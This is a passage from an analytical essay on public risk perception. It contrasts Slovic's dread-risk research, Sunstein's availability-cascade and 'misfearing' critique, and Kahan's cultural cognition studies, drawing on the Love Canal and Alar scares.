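Dread risk matters most for politics. The higher a hazard scores on dread risk, the riskier lay people think it is and the more strictly they want government to regulate it. The experts' judgments of risk were unrelated to any of the nine qualities.

The pattern held when Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the original study with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013. The ranking of the 30 hazards had barely changed in 35 years, and nuclear power now ranked second, after handguns. Dread had become even more important, and it now had more to do with whether people chose a risk and could control it.

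But the paradigm explains differences between hazards much better than differences between people. When Slovic and colleagues analysed their 95 lay respondents' ratings one hazard at a time, people who rated a hazard as less voluntary or less controllable were hardly more likely to rate it as risky. The strongest such link was a correlation of 0.32 between involuntariness and perceived risk for pesticides, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. The links may have been weak partly because the respondents largely agreed. Another team deliberately surveyed 367 people with varied opinions of nuclear power, from environmentalists to nuclear engineers, and found many of the expected links. Even so, dread and novelty leave much of the disagreement between people unexplained.

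The wording of the question is a deeper problem. The instructions, which Fox-Glassman and Weber kept as close as they could to the original, told people to consider the risk of dying. Someone who gave nuclear power a high score because its dangers are unfair was not quite answering that question. She may have been expressing a value, or her dislike of nuclear power may have led her to overestimate the chance of death, and we cannot tell which from a single score.

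### Two hazards with the same expected deaths

A preference need not be an error. Suppose, for example, that 10 skiers die every year at a ski resort, having chosen to take the risk. A chemical plant has a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident that would kill 1,000 neighbours, who gain nothing from the plant.

- Expected deaths from skiing: 10 a year.
- Expected deaths from the plant: 1/100 × 1,000 = 10 a year.

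An analyst who looks only at expected deaths has to treat the two risks as equally bad. A citizen could accept both figures and still want the government to deal with the plant first. The skiers chose their risk and enjoy the benefits, while the plant's neighbours bear a danger for someone else's profit. A thousand deaths at once could also destroy a town, which 10 scattered deaths would not. Accident statistics can't refute these reasons, because they are not claims about probability.

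Preferring the plant would not be an error either. The chance that it kills nobody in a decade is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, and some people may find that more attractive than 100 certain deaths. The availability heuristic can also reduce alarm, because in most decades the neighbours would have no accident to remember.

The citizen cannot justify every demand by her values, however. Suppose she counts each death from a risk imposed by others as three deaths from risks people took willingly. The plant then counts as 30 deaths a year, and she should be ready to spend up to three times as much on removing that danger. If engineers cut the chance of an accident to 1 in 10,000, expected deaths fall to 0.1 a year, which she should count as 0.3, so skiing should now worry her more. To worry equally about the plant and skiing, she would have to count each imposed death as 100 willing ones. If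 her demands stay the same after the risk has fallen a hundredfold, she is probably neglecting probability, unless she objects to imposing any risk of death, which would also rule out most traffic.

Fischhoff and two other researchers built this kind of weighting into an index for comparing energy technologies:

*R* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Each *x* measures one kind of harm, and each *w* is the importance society gives it. Their example included deaths among the public, deaths among workers, illness, unknown risk and dread risk. The ranking of the technologies depended on the weights, and as Slovic and colleagues stress, scientists have no special insight into what society should value. But if people dread a technology because they overestimate how many people it kills, an index that adds their dread to the death toll puts that mistake into the policy.

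### Accidents as warnings

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, and experts expected few or no later cancers. Yet it transformed the American nuclear industry. Slovic attributes this to the accident's "signal value", meaning that people can take an accident as evidence that a technology is more dangerous, or less well understood, than they had thought.

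Slovic and colleagues asked 21 women to rate 10 imaginary accidents. Some, such as a bus skidding on ice, revealed little about future danger. Others, such as a crash caused by a badly designed steering system in a new model of car, revealed a danger that could recur. The number of deaths predicted how much grief the women thought an accident would cause. But how much an accident revealed about future danger, rather than the number of deaths, predicted how worried they would be and how much effort they thought should go into preventing another.

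In a larger study, 78 students considered 30 hazards and rated how strongly an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning for each. These ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the best combination of dread risk and unknown risk, and 0.94 with the students' ratings of how serious the accident was. The second correlation may be partly due to the same students making both sets of ratings and wanting to be consistent.

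Reacting to a signal can be good reasoning. Suppose engineers think there is a 5 per cent chance that a reactor design is flawed. A flawed reactor has a certain kind of breakdown with probability 1 in 100 each year, and a sound one with probability 1 in 10,000. If the breakdown happens, the chance that the design is flawed becomes:

(0.05 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.0001) ≈ 84 per cent

This calculation doesn't depend on whether the breakdown killed anyone. But a reaction to a signal, unlike a complaint about unfairness, is a belief about facts, and further investigation can show that it was wrong.

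In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues asked why risks that experts consider minor often cause strong public concern and large economic effects. In their framework, scientists, journalists, campaigners and officials all strengthen or weaken information about a hazard as they pass it on. The public's reaction then has effects of its own, such as lost sales, lawsuits and new regulation, which can spread to other companies or technologies.

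This framework is close to the idea of an availability cascade, but much looser. MacGillivray and Pidgeon, in *Risk and rationality*, report the criticism that the framework joins theories that contradict one another. They suggest that the critics may have mistaken a way of organising research for a theory. If MacGillivray and Pidgeon are right, the framework can't compete with Kuran and Sunstein's account, because it makes few predictions that could fail. They also discuss a worry about the whole field, that when officials call something a "risk" issue, they can turn questions about who controls a technology and who will answer for it if it goes wrong into a technical question about harm.

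Slovic took up part of that worry in his work on trust, asking students how imaginary news reports would affect their trust in the managers of a nuclear power plant. Bad news, such as managers lying to the government, lowered trust much more than good news, such as a year without safety problems, raised it. The most effective good news was that local people had been given the power to shut the plant down. The imbalance may be rational, because honest managers seldom lie to regulators, so a lie is stronger evidence about their character than a quiet year, which dishonest managers can also have. It also means that officials who lose people's trust may be unable to reassure them even when they are telling the truth.

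### Sunstein's case against "rival rationality"

Slovic concluded that lay people's judgments of risk have a "rival rationality" that deserves respect alongside that of experts. In *The Laws of Fear* (2001; final version in the *Harvard Law Review*, 2002), Sunstein reviewed a book of Slovic's collected papers and drew nearly the opposite lesson. He called the book admirable but argued that its evidence mostly supports a technocratic view, in which government follows the science and tries to correct the public's mistakes. "Because people are prone to error," he wrote, "what matters, most of the time, is actual risk, not perceived risk."

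One of his objections is that dread may only reflect a mistake about the number of deaths. If people dread a hazard because they think it kills far more people than it does, their dread should fade once they learn the facts. But if they dread it because it would kill them slowly and painfully, that is a good reason to spend more on preventing it.

Slovic's own research on "intuitive toxicology" gave Sunstein evidence that such mistakes are common. Slovic had asked toxicologists and ordinary people whether they agreed with statements such as "There is no safe level of exposure to a cancer-causing agent." Ordinary people tended to think of chemicals as either safe or dangerous and paid much less attention to the dose. A parent who thinks this way will fear a trace of a carcinogen almost as much as a spoonful. The statement about safe levels is more reasonable than it looks, because the EPA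 also assumed that any dose adds some risk when it calculated the danger of Alar, but people make a mistake when they ignore how small the added risk can be.

Sunstein also questions whether voluntariness is a separate quality, because few risks are wholly chosen or wholly imposed. Passengers choose to fly but can't inspect the aircraft, and people in a smoggy city could move away. He thinks that when people call a risk involuntary, they usually mean that those exposed don't know about it or could avoid it only with great difficulty or expense. Regulators can investigate both, and may find that a risk people resent as imposed is easy to avoid. This makes the idea more precise but leaves out part of the complaint. The chemical plant's neighbours may object that the owner had no right to endanger them, even if they knew about the danger and could easily move away.

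Sunstein's most damaging evidence is the affect heuristic, which Slovic himself helped to discover. People who use it judge both the risks and the benefits of a thing by their overall feeling about it. Many dangerous things are also very useful, but the more beneficial people think a technology is, the less risky they tend to think it is. Melissa Finucane, Slovic and others found that this tendency became stronger when people had to answer quickly. In another of their experiments, many people who read that nuclear power had large benefits then judged it less risky, although they had learned nothing about its risks. Reading only that the risks were low also made the benefits seem larger.

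These experiments cast doubt on the idea that citizens get the facts right and then weigh them by their values, because their values may have altered what they take to be the facts. However, the affect heuristic does not determine everyone's judgments. An earlier study that Slovic and colleagues describe found that some people saw risk and benefit as opposites, while others saw certain activities as both risky and highly beneficial. Experts are subject to the heuristic too. Slovic and others found that toxicologists' judgments of chemicals at very low doses correlated with how much they liked or disliked those chemicals.

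As in *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein accepts that values explain part of the gap between experts and the public, but not most of it. He also concedes that experts can have biases and agendas, and that science is often incomplete and can't settle policy alone.

Sunstein's other complaint is that Slovic says too little about how people frighten one another. He offers cascades to fill the gap and calls this perhaps a "friendly amendment". That description is fair, because Slovic's surveys measure what individuals think and cannot show where they got their views.

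### Do people know which dangers kill most?

An important question is whether people who want more protection from a danger also overestimate it. Sunstein says people make "huge blunders" about causes of death. Slovic and colleagues say that lay people asked to estimate annual deaths give figures somewhat like the technical estimates. Both sides rely on research by Slovic's group.

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because people can rank dangers well while getting the numbers badly wrong. Someone might think that botulism kills 500 people a year and heart disease 100,000, when the true figures are 2 and 700,000. Her estimate for botulism is 250 times too high and her estimate for heart disease is a seventh of the true figure, but she still knows that heart disease kills more people.

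The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, in *Priorities for Preventive Action*, tested the two explanations against each other by surveying 3,000 Americans about 100 life-threatening risks. They compared risks in pairs, which gave him separate measures of how deadly they thought each risk was, how unfair it was to its victims, how far government had a duty to protect people from it, and how much priority it should get. Perceived deaths correlated with actual deaths at 0.82. But people's judgments about victims and the role of government explained more of their priorities than perceived deaths did, among both Democrats and Republicans.

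Respondents gave terrorism the third-highest priority but ranked it only 51st for deaths, near bicycle accidents and tornadoes. They considered it more unfair to its victims than anything except child abuse. So at least for terrorism, the demand for protection does not come from a belief that it is one of the biggest killers.

This survey is the best evidence for Slovic's side because it separates people's beliefs from their priorities, which ratings of "risk" do not. But it is not conclusive. People who judged terrorism to be about as deadly as tornadoes may still have overestimated both. Friedman also acknowledges that people may cite unfairness to justify policies they support for other reasons. And the survey covered 100 familiar categories of danger, not a new and disputed hazard that people have to judge quickly during a neighbourhood scare.

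### Reading Love Canal through values

Hazardous waste sites fit the pattern of Slovic's surveys. In the late 1980s, the EPA compared its experts' priorities with the public's. Sunstein recounts that the public placed such sites among its top five health concerns, while the experts did not give them a high rating. The experts gave a high rating to indoor radon, which the public put near the bottom.

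Even under Sunstein's stricter test, the Love Canal residents' exposure counts as involuntary. Many families had bought their homes without knowing what lay under the school. Once the state had declared an emergency, hardly anyone would buy those homes, so leaving could cost a family most of its savings. However, the claim that residents gained nothing from the chemicals is not quite right, since many of them worked in the local chemical plants.

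The sociologist Adeline Levine began interviewing residents and attending their meetings in 1978. Her book *Love Canal: Science, Politics, and People* (1982) traces much of their distrust to how officials behaved. The health department gave families lists of chemical readings from their homes but could not tell them what the numbers meant for their health. When Gibbs and a cancer researcher, Beverly Paigen, presented a survey suggesting that illness clustered along buried streambeds, officials dismissed it as the work of housewives. In February 1979, the state itself reported more pregnancy problems in the wetter areas.

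The state responded by drawing a line again, as it had the previous summer. It offered to move pregnant women and children under two from the outer streets, but only until the youngest child turned two. Parents could reasonably ask why a house that was unsafe for a baby was safe for a three-year-old. There may have been a good medical reason, since foetuses and infants are more vulnerable, but parents still couldn't tell from that how safe an older child was. Tenants of a nearby public housing project, most of them Black, had a different grievance, because the state's main remedy was to buy people's houses and they didn't own any.

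These complaints were about how officials treated people, so low cancer figures would not have resolved them. They also provide an argument for the second evacuation, which the health evidence does not support. Even if the outer streets were fairly safe, it may have been unfair to leave about 700 families in homes they could not sell because of waste they had not buried and an emergency they had not declared. This argument supports buying the houses of those who wanted to leave, but not telling them that their chromosomes were damaged.

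Residents' values also seem to have shaped their beliefs. Two other sociologists, Martha Fowlkes and Patricia Miller, interviewed families in the outer area. Parents of young children tended to believe that the chemicals had spread widely, while older residents with no children at home more often thought the danger had stayed near the canal. Parents have more to lose from wrongly assuming safety, which gives them good reason to act as if the chemicals have spread but no extra evidence that they have.

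Levine published her book long before Sunstein criticised Slovic, and she did not use Slovic's scales. Her interviews are direct evidence of distrust and a sense of unfairness, but we can only infer that these feelings, more than false beliefs about illness, drove residents' demand to leave. The timing of the final protests counts against that inference, because residents took the EPA officials hostage two days after learning of the chromosome study.

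### Reading Alar through values

Reading the alarm over Alar as an expression of values requires more inference, because Rall and Landrigan defended the science behind the alarm, not the public's way of judging risk. Still, Alar had several of the qualities that Slovic's respondents disliked. Shoppers could not see it or wash it off. Children, who took in the most for their weight, could not choose or understand the risk. The growers who sprayed it got most of the benefit, which was largely better colour, firmer fruit and an easier harvest.

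That small benefit makes zero tolerance more reasonable than it would be for a medicine. A parent could believe the EPA's estimate that exposure during six years of early childhood added a cancer risk of about 1 in 73,000, and still see no reason for a child to take that risk for a redder apple. By Starr's rule, people will accept only an eighth of the risk if the benefit is halved. The affect heuristic predicts the same hostility to Alar for a less respectable reason, which is that people who see little use in a chemical tend to think it more dangerous than it is. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have had to ask parents how likely they thought cancer was and whether they would accept that risk.

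Buying oranges instead of apples for a few weeks in 1989 cost almost nothing, so it is consistent with either explanation. The caller who asked whether apple juice belonged in a toxic waste dump plainly had the facts wrong, and concern for fairness or children would not make the question sensible. Sunstein's test also has a different result here than at Love Canal, because parents who knew about Alar could avoid it cheaply by giving their children other fruit. Reliable labels on untreated apples might therefore have met most of the objection without a ban, although children whose parents did not read labels would still have been exposed.

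### What each account explains

The value account better explains which dangers arouse people. Publicity alone is not enough. In 1988, the EPA and the Surgeon General urged Americans to test their homes for radon, which the agency said caused thousands of deaths a year, and most people did nothing. The warning was official and the numbers were frightening, but people had nobody to blame for the radon. Homeowners also had to pay for repairs themselves, which may have dampened their interest.

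The cascade account is better at explaining when people become alarmed, and how fast. Growers had been using Alar for two decades, and it was just as hard to avoid, just as cosmetic and just as likely to reach children in January 1989 as in March. Since people's values hadn't changed either, they can't explain the panic, but a change in what people heard from television, schools and one another can. Values also can't explain why people feared Alar but largely ignored the other pesticides in the council's report, which also reached children without their consent. The broadcast had presented Alar as the worst carcinogen in the food supply.

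The two accounts are therefore more compatible than the dispute suggests. An availability entrepreneur trying to start a cascade will do better with a story about poisoned children than with one about radon, and people who repeat the story may care sincerely about fairness while being wrong about the numbers. The accounts conflict only over what would happen if people learned the facts. Fear that rests on error should shrink when someone gets accurate figures in private from a source she trusts, whereas someone whose fear rests on values will accept the figures and still want protection. The panel that Governor Carey appointed in 1980 might have tested this at Love Canal, but by then few residents trusted anyone the state had chosen.

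## Do cultural values decide which dangers people fear?

Dread and unfairness help explain why Americans fear nuclear power more than bicycles, but they are less useful for explaining why two neighbours with similar jobs and schooling disagree about nuclear power. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that such neighbours are really disagreeing about how people should live.

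### Dirt, danger and blame

Douglas came to this idea through her work on taboos. In many traditional societies, people believe that adultery or disloyalty brings on epidemics and natural disasters, which gives everyone a reason to disapprove of it. She thought modern people reason in much the same way. Shoes seem dirty on a dining table because they don't belong there, even though they aren't dirty in themselves. Douglas and Wildavsky argued that people likewise tend to see danger in whatever offends their idea of a good society.

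They sorted those ideas on two scales. One, which Douglas called "group", concerns whether people should look after one another or fend for themselves. The other, "grid", concerns whether rank, sex, race or family should determine what a person may do. A person's positions on the two scales make up her cultural worldview.

People who value equality and community blame commerce for inequality and selfishness, so they readily believe that industry is poisoning people. Individualists doubt such claims because they would justify restricting markets. People who favour hierarchy doubt them too, because an environmental disaster would reflect badly on those in charge.

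In *Cultural Cognition and Public Policy*, Kahan and Braman (2005) call the evidence in *Risk and Culture* plausible but impressionistic. They also point out that the book doesn't systematically explain why people's fears should match their worldviews. Elsewhere, Douglas and Wildavsky suggested that people hold their beliefs about danger because those beliefs help sustain their way of life. But a belief can be useful to a group without anyone in the group holding it, so something else must explain how people come to hold it.

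### Turning worldviews into a questionnaire

Wildavsky's doctoral student Karl Dake made the first attempt to measure worldviews, using surveys of people in San Francisco and Oakland. He built a separate scale for each worldview. Kahan describes two problems with this approach in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*. People's answers within a scale were often inconsistent, and one person could score high on both hierarchy and equality, which left the theory with no clear prediction about what that person would fear.

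Another problem is that Dake's scale for equality included complaints about technological growth and the misuse of expert knowledge. Anyone who agrees with those will probably worry about technology, whatever they think of equality.

Kahan, Slovic and others replaced these scales with two, each running from one extreme to its opposite, so that everyone has a single position on each. Respondents said how far they agreed with 32 statements, such as:

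- **Hierarchy:** "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country."
- **Equality:** "Our society would be better off if the distribution of wealth was more equal."
- **Individualism:** "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives."
- **Community:** "It's society's responsibility to make sure everyone's basic needs are met."

None of the 32 mentions pollution or technology, which is a clear improvement on Dake.

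Kahan's group use the term cultural cognition for the tendency to form factual beliefs about danger that fit one's worldview. They explain it through several psychological processes rather than through the idea that beliefs serve the group. The most important is identity-protective cognition, which means accepting or rejecting evidence so as to stay in line with a group one belongs to. A hunter who decided that guns make homes less safe might lose his friends' respect and would gain little politically, since one person's opinion hardly ever changes the law. Kahan thinks people judge evidence this way without realising it.

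### Three models of how people judge risk

In 2005 Sunstein published *Laws of Fear*, which drew together his work on public fears. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) reviewed it for the *Harvard Law Review* in *Fear of Democracy* and argued that he had overlooked culture. They contrasted three models of how people judge risk, which Kahan later set out side by side in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*.

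Economists tend to see people as rational weighers, who on the whole compare costs and benefits well. A rational weigher takes a dangerous job if the extra pay is worth the risk, and any fear she feels results from that calculation. In Sunstein's model, people are irrational weighers, whose mental shortcuts and emotions make them get the comparison wrong. Kahan's group prefer a third model, the cultural evaluator. She often asks what it would mean for the law to treat an activity as dangerous, and whether that would honour or insult her values, rather than weighing costs and benefits at all.

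Suppose a state proposes requiring gun owners to lock up their weapons. A rational weigher compares the accidents this would prevent with the burglaries in which someone couldn't reach a gun in time. An irrational weigher tries to do the same, but overestimates the accidents after watching a report about a toddler who found a pistol. A cultural evaluator sees a law that treats gun owners as a menace, and she welcomes or resents it depending on her own values.

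The third model combines two claims that are easy to confuse. In *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, a blog post about the review, Kahan (2005) wrote that people who value equality and community want stricter gun laws more because they hate what guns stand for than because they expect to be safer. If so, they may have no unusual beliefs about guns. But Kahan and Braman argue that citizens of every outlook care about safety and sincerely disagree about how to achieve it, because their values affect which facts they accept. Some people may fit the first description and others the second. Only the second is about belief, and Sunstein could still answer that cultural cognition is itself a kind of error.

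### Which examples, and whose word?

Kahan's sharpest criticism of Sunstein is that the availability heuristic, by which people judge a danger by the examples that come to mind, doesn't explain why some examples come to mind and others don't. Kahan points out that far more children drown by accident than are accidentally shot, yet people find the shootings easier to recall. He notes that after a school massacre, some people conclude that guns are too easy to get, and others that too few law-abiding people carry them.

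The massacre is the better example. Everyone has the same vivid memory, so vividness alone can't explain why they draw opposite lessons from it. The drownings are less convincing, because news coverage might explain the difference. Kahan answers that news outlets cover what their audiences want to hear about. That may be true, but it would apply to Americans in general, and his theory is about why Americans disagree.

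Worldviews also affect whom people believe. Few people can check for themselves whether contaminated groundwater causes leukaemia, so most have to take somebody's word for it. Kahan and Braman argue that they will tend to trust people who share their values. If slightly more than half of a group with shared values holds one opinion, its members will hear more arguments for that opinion than against it, and those who disagree will keep quiet to avoid censure. Kahan and Braman cite Kuran on why dissenters keep quiet and Sunstein on how discussion makes a group more extreme.

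They are in effect describing an availability cascade within one group, while another group may have a cascade in the opposite direction. The cultural explanation therefore adds to Kuran and Sunstein's account more than it replaces it, because it suggests where a cascade will stop.

Kahan and Braman report Slovic's finding that even toxicologists' worldviews helped to explain whether they trusted animal studies as a guide to cancer risk. The case against Alar rested on such studies.

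### What the national survey found

*Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2005) describes the survey behind the review. Interviewers telephoned 1,844 American adults between June and September 2004, with a response rate of about 42 per cent. They asked about nuclear power, global warming, pollution, guns and abortion. People could strongly agree, agree, disagree or strongly disagree with each statement, such as "It is dangerous to live near a nuclear power plant."

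The researchers combined the first three subjects into one score for environmental risk. They divided people into four groups by whether they scored above or below the sample's median on each worldview scale. In the table, higher numbers mean a group saw more danger, and the midpoint of the four-point range is 2.5.

| Worldview | Environment | Guns | Abortion (danger to the woman's health) |
|---|---|---|---|
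| Hierarchical individualists | 2.80 | 2.26 | 2.73 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 3.06 | 2.59 | 2.93 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 3.23 | 2.69 | 2.40 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 3.35 | 2.94 | 2.47 |

Hierarchical people saw less danger than others in guns and pollution but more in abortion. Differences in how timid people are can't easily explain this pattern, and neither can a mental shortcut that everyone uses in the same way.

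However, the differences were moderate. The largest gap on the environment was about half a point on the four-point scale, and even the least worried group leaned towards agreeing that the dangers were real. On this subject, worldview affected how worried people were more than whether they were worried.

The survey also suggested a reason why earlier studies had found that white men worry less than other Americans about many dangers. Black and white respondents with similar worldviews were roughly equally worried about the environment. Once the researchers allowed for the unusually low concern among hierarchical white men, the difference between men and women disappeared as well. On abortion, by contrast, hierarchical women saw more danger than their sex or worldview alone would suggest.

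The researchers had predicted both patterns from a theory about status. The theory holds that in a traditional social order, men gain respect from industry, public office and guns, and women gain it from motherhood. Men and women therefore resist or welcome a claim of danger depending on what it implies about the role that earns them respect.

The researchers had not predicted that Black egalitarians would see more danger in abortion than white egalitarians did. They later suggested that some Black Americans affirm traditional family values to counter racist stereotypes, but acknowledged that this was conjecture. The explanation may be right, but a theory of status is hard to prove wrong if it can be extended like this after each surprise.

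### Did the survey measure beliefs?

In his reply to the review, Sunstein objected that asking whether a risk is "serious" mixes fact and value. Two people might agree that pollution kills 50,000 Americans a year but disagree about whether that is serious. Their answers would show that they have different values, which nobody doubts, but not that those values had changed what they believed about the facts.

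This objection matters most for guns, where worldviews had their largest effect. The score for gun risk combined eight statements, including "I favor stronger gun control laws" and one that there are already too many restrictions on firearms. The measure of individualism included the statement that government regulations are almost always a waste of time and money. Part of the result is therefore that people who dislike regulation in general also dislike it for guns.

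Other statements were plainly about facts, such as the claim that fewer people commit violent crimes when citizens may carry concealed handguns. The researchers averaged the answers to this one with the rest. But Kahan and Braman report similar divisions over whether the death penalty deters murder and whether regulating business helps the economy. Those are questions about cause and effect, so Sunstein's objection weakens the finding but doesn't refute it. Asking people how many deaths they thought each hazard caused would have been a clearer test.

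Sunstein also suggested that beliefs about danger might shape people's worldviews, rather than the other way round. Lois Gibbs may be an example, since her alarm about Love Canal turned her into a campaigner. When a reader of his blog raised the same question, Kahan said he could see why someone who values equality would come to think industry dangerous. But he couldn't see why fear of nuclear power would make anyone want boys raised to be more sensitive, which is one of the opinions on the equality scale. He added that Ellen Peters, a colleague of Slovic's, had used statistical modelling to compare the two explanations, and that the data better fitted his view that worldviews shape beliefs about danger.

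The point about boys is good, but it works less well for opinions about government, which a frightening experience with a polluter could easily change. The modelling is weaker evidence, because several causal explanations can fit the same survey. Another reader suggested that culture affects whether people own guns or know gun owners, and that those people learn firsthand how strict the law already is. Kahan admitted that the survey had not asked what people knew about gun laws.

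### An experiment on an unfamiliar technology

An experiment gets around part of this problem. Kahan's group asked about 1,850 Americans about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials on the scale of atoms and molecules. About 80 per cent of the public had heard little or nothing about it. Some participants received no information, and others read a balanced account of its possible risks and benefits. Kahan gives estimates, from a statistical model, of how many people with each worldview would say that the benefits outweigh the risks:

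| Worldview | No information | After balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 61% | 86% |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 61% | 23% |

The two groups did not differ at first, but reading the same text moved them 63 percentage points apart. Most participants had no opinion about nanotechnology beforehand, so their worldviews can't have come from their opinions about it. This is much better evidence than the survey provides that something about people's outlook affects how they respond to information about risk.

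Asking whether benefits outweigh risks still does not isolate a change in factual belief, because it invites people to apply their values, just as the word "serious" does. An egalitarian could believe every sentence she read yet give the profits less weight than an individualist would.

The experiment also casts doubt on the common argument that people will stop fearing a technology once they understand it. The few participants who already knew about nanotechnology viewed it more favourably. But they also worried less about guns, nuclear power, genetically modified food and the internet, and they could not have learned about those by reading about nanotechnology. Kahan found that hierarchical individualists were more likely to have taken an interest in nanotechnology, so cultural outlook probably explains both why these participants knew about it and why they worried less.

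### Dangers that don't divide people

Sunstein's other objection was that most risks don't divide people along cultural lines. People of every outlook think drunk driving is dangerous, and hardly anyone's opinion of food poisoning depends on their view of equal rights. Kahan's group chose guns, abortion and the environment because they expected these topics to divide people culturally, so the survey can't show how common such divisions are.

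Kahan accepts that history determines which dangers divide people. Hierarchical people in England need not feel the same about guns as hierarchical Americans, because guns have meant different things in the two countries. This is sensible, but it means the theory explains disputes better than it predicts them. Nanotechnology divided people sharply in the experiment, yet it has never become a political dispute like gun control. Balanced information may be enough to divide people in a survey but not to start a political conflict.

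### How much do worldviews explain?

Researchers often judge a theory like this by how much of the variation in people's answers it explains. Kahan and colleagues first calculated this using characteristics such as age, sex, race, education, party and political ideology, then added the two worldview scales.

| Subject | Variation explained without worldviews | With worldviews |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 21% | 27% |
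| Guns | 27% | 40% |
| Abortion | 18% | 21% |

They describe the first increase as nearly 30 per cent, which is correct as a proportion of 21, but the increase is only 6 percentage points. Nearly three quarters of the variation in environmental worry remained unexplained. However, these figures may understate the influence of worldviews, because a person's worldview may also affect which party she joins, and the calculation attributes to party any variation that both could explain.

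Kahan and Braman say that worldviews predicted environmental worries more strongly than any other factor. This is true of hierarchy but not of individualism. On a common scale, hierarchy had an effect of 0.27, party 0.18 and individualism only 0.09. An effect of 0.27 means that a move of one standard deviation towards hierarchy, which is fairly large, went with a drop in worry of about a sixth of a step on the four-point scale.

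The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg had already criticised cultural theory on these grounds, finding that scales like Dake's explained only about 5 to 10 per cent of the variation in perceived risk. Kahan replies to such critics that translating American statements into Swedish is a poor test, because a complaint about "welfare cheats" may mean something different in Sweden, or nothing at all. He suspects that his own scales would also do badly there. This is fair, but researchers who write new statements for each country could end up keeping whichever ones happen to predict people's fears.

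A worldview scale that explains only 9 per cent of the variation in worry can still matter politically. That percentage means a correlation of 0.3 between worldview and worry. If both follow a bell curve and people are split into halves on each, about 60 per cent of the more egalitarian half will be in the more worried half, compared with 40 per cent of the less egalitarian half. A gap that size could easily decide a referendum, even though worldview is a poor guide to what any one person thinks.

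The psychologist Sander van der Linden has questioned whether the theory is about culture at all. He sees it as an account of why groups with opposing politics disagree about a few contentious issues. The results on abortion give him some support. The researchers found that the effect of hierarchy came largely from four statements about gay marriage, the women's movement, the traditional family and whether society has become too feminine. People's opinions about women's roles can be expected to predict what they say about abortion.

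Kahan and Braman argue that worldviews are not just politics under another name. On most of the issues they studied, worldviews predicted people's opinions regardless of how much they knew about politics, while party and ideology predicted only the opinions of people who knew a fair amount. Many citizens can't say what a conservative is supposed to think about nuclear power, but they know whether they resent being told what to do.

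Cultural theorists also disagree about whether a worldview belongs to a person or an institution. The anthropologist Steve Rayner argued for the institution, saying that people take on different outlooks as they move between settings. Someone might defer to the experts at the chemical plant where he works and distrust them at a residents' meeting the same evening. Kahan replies that people's belief or doubt about climate change stays the same wherever they are. He also says that nobody has properly tested Rayner's idea, which would require assigning people to different settings at random and seeing whether their fears changed.

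### Wildavsky and the two scares

Nobody measured the worldviews of the residents of Love Canal or the parents who threw away apple juice, so any cultural account of their fears is a guess. It is not a very promising guess for Alar, because schools and shops across the country got rid of apples within weeks, and the people running them were probably not all egalitarians. The theory fits the later arguments better. A libertarian magazine played down the harm at Love Canal, while the campaign group that Gibbs founded still stresses it. These are only two examples, but each took the side that Douglas and Wildavsky would have expected.

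Wildavsky, one of the founders of cultural theory, supplied much of the evidence for the view that these fears were mistakes. For both scares, Kuran and Sunstein relied on his book *But Is It True?* (1995), in which he and his students examined a series of environmental alarms and found many of them unfounded. He thought culture helped to explain why people believed in dangers that the science did not support.

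Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, argue instead that worldviews pervade judgments of risk, including those of experts, so a democracy can't simply dismiss public fears as products of bounded rationality. Whether governments should act on those fears is a separate question. A cultural explanation does not make a fear correct. Someone whose dislike of big companies leads her to believe that a factory is poisoning her street may be wrong.

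She may also be right about the danger. Hooker's chemicals did get into people's homes at Love Canal, whatever the residents thought of corporations. A cultural explanation applies equally to people who are not afraid, so a hierarchical individualist who dismisses the danger is no more credible than she is. Neither person's values show whether a chemical is harmful. That takes physical evidence, such as an experiment to see whether UDMH causes tumours in mice.

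The same caution applies to critics of these alarms. Cultural cognition might lead a sceptic to overlook a mistake like Kuran and Sunstein's about cancer "by age six", but careless copying would explain the mistake just as well.

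## Is reasoning from one's values just another kind of error?

Sunstein accepted that people with different values often fear different things, but he did not think this made their fears more reasonable. In *Misfearing* (2006), his reply to the review of *Laws of Fear*, he argued that cultural cognition is itself a product of bounded rationality. He uses "misfearing" to mean being afraid when there is no significant danger, or neglecting a serious one.

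Sunstein traced cultural differences in fear largely to social influence and what he calls normative bias. Social influence means that people's judgments follow what others think or seem to think. Normative bias means that people's moral and political commitments affect what they believe about the facts. For example, a woman who distrusts companies may readily believe friends who tell her that a factory's smoke causes asthma. But her distrust is weak evidence about the smoke, and so is her friends' agreement if they all reasoned as she did.

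Kahan's group had also explained some fears as a result of competition for status, as when men who gain respect from owning guns resist the claim that guns are dangerous. This is also consistent with Sunstein's argument, because a threat to a man's standing is not evidence that his gun is safe. Sunstein concluded, "Democracies respond to people's values, but not their errors."

Kahan's group would accept much of this description, since they too think that people adopt the opinions of those who share their values. They dispute whether this should be called "bounded rationality", which depends on how broadly the term is defined. If it means relying on shortcuts for lack of time, information or mental capacity, normative bias need not be an example, since someone with plenty of all three may still believe what suits her. If it means any failure to reason perfectly, Sunstein is right by definition,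 and no experiment could test his claim.

In a short reply, Kahan and Slovic separated two questions. They asked whether the shortcuts and biases of bounded rationality can explain cultural cognition, and answered no. They also asked whether beliefs that people form through cultural cognition should guide the law, and answered "sometimes". So even if cultural cognition is not a shortcut, lawmakers may have good reason to ignore a belief it produces.

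### A way to test the disagreement

Sunstein's view of the psychology could be tested. Kahan recalled, in a talk he posted on the website of his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, that the view had seemed plausible but nobody had checked it. His group spent much of the next decade testing it.

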